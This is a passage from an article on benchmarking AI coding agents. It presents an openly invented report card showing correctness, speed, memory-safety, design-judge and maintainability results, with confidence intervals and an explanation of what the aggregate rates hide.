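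SlopCodeBench avoids this problem by measuring erosion in every program an agent produces, whether or not it passes. But its average therefore includes broken programs, which may look simpler because they lack features.

### A report card for one agent

The following report card applies these remedies to an invented agent. A real report card would begin with the versions of the model and the harness, the instructions, the machine and the date. The benchmark has 200 tasks, and the agent attempts each one once, making up to four submissions. Sixty tasks include a test with a very large input, and another fifty include leak checks, a strict memory limit and inputs that cause errors. The judge accepts a submission if its output is correct on the ordinary tests. Apart from the acceptance results, all rows describe the agent's final programs.

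| Measure | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 150 of 375 | 40% | – |
| Tasks with correct output | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| Correct and fast enough on the large input | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42% to 67% |
| Correct and without memory faults | 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| Passed every check the task included | 132 of 200 | 66% | 59% to 72% |
| Well designed, according to an AI judge | 60 of 100 correct programs | 60% | 50% to 69% |
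| Judge agreed with human reviewers | 43 of 50 programs | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Later change succeeded, starting from the agent's code | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40% to 69% |
| Same change succeeded, starting from a reference program | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

The first row has no interval because submissions for the same task are not independent, so the formula would make the figure look more precise than it is. The speed and memory results count programs with wrong output as failures, so the card should also break those failures down by cause. Of the 60 programs tested with a large input, 15 gave wrong output on the ordinary tests and 12 were correct but too slow. Of the 50 tested for memory faults, 10 gave wrong output and 6 were correct but mishandled memory.

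About a quarter of the agent's correct programs (12 of 45) were too slow, which matters to a developer with large inputs, but neither the acceptance rate nor the task success rate shows this. The evidence on design is weaker. Ten later changes succeeded only when they started from the reference program, and four succeeded only when they started from the agent's code, so the success rate was 15 percentage points lower with the agent's code. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 33 points worse to 3 points better for the agent's code, so chance could explain it. With four times as many changes in the same proportions, the interval would run from 24 to 6 points worse, which would be good evidence that the agent's code makes later changes harder.
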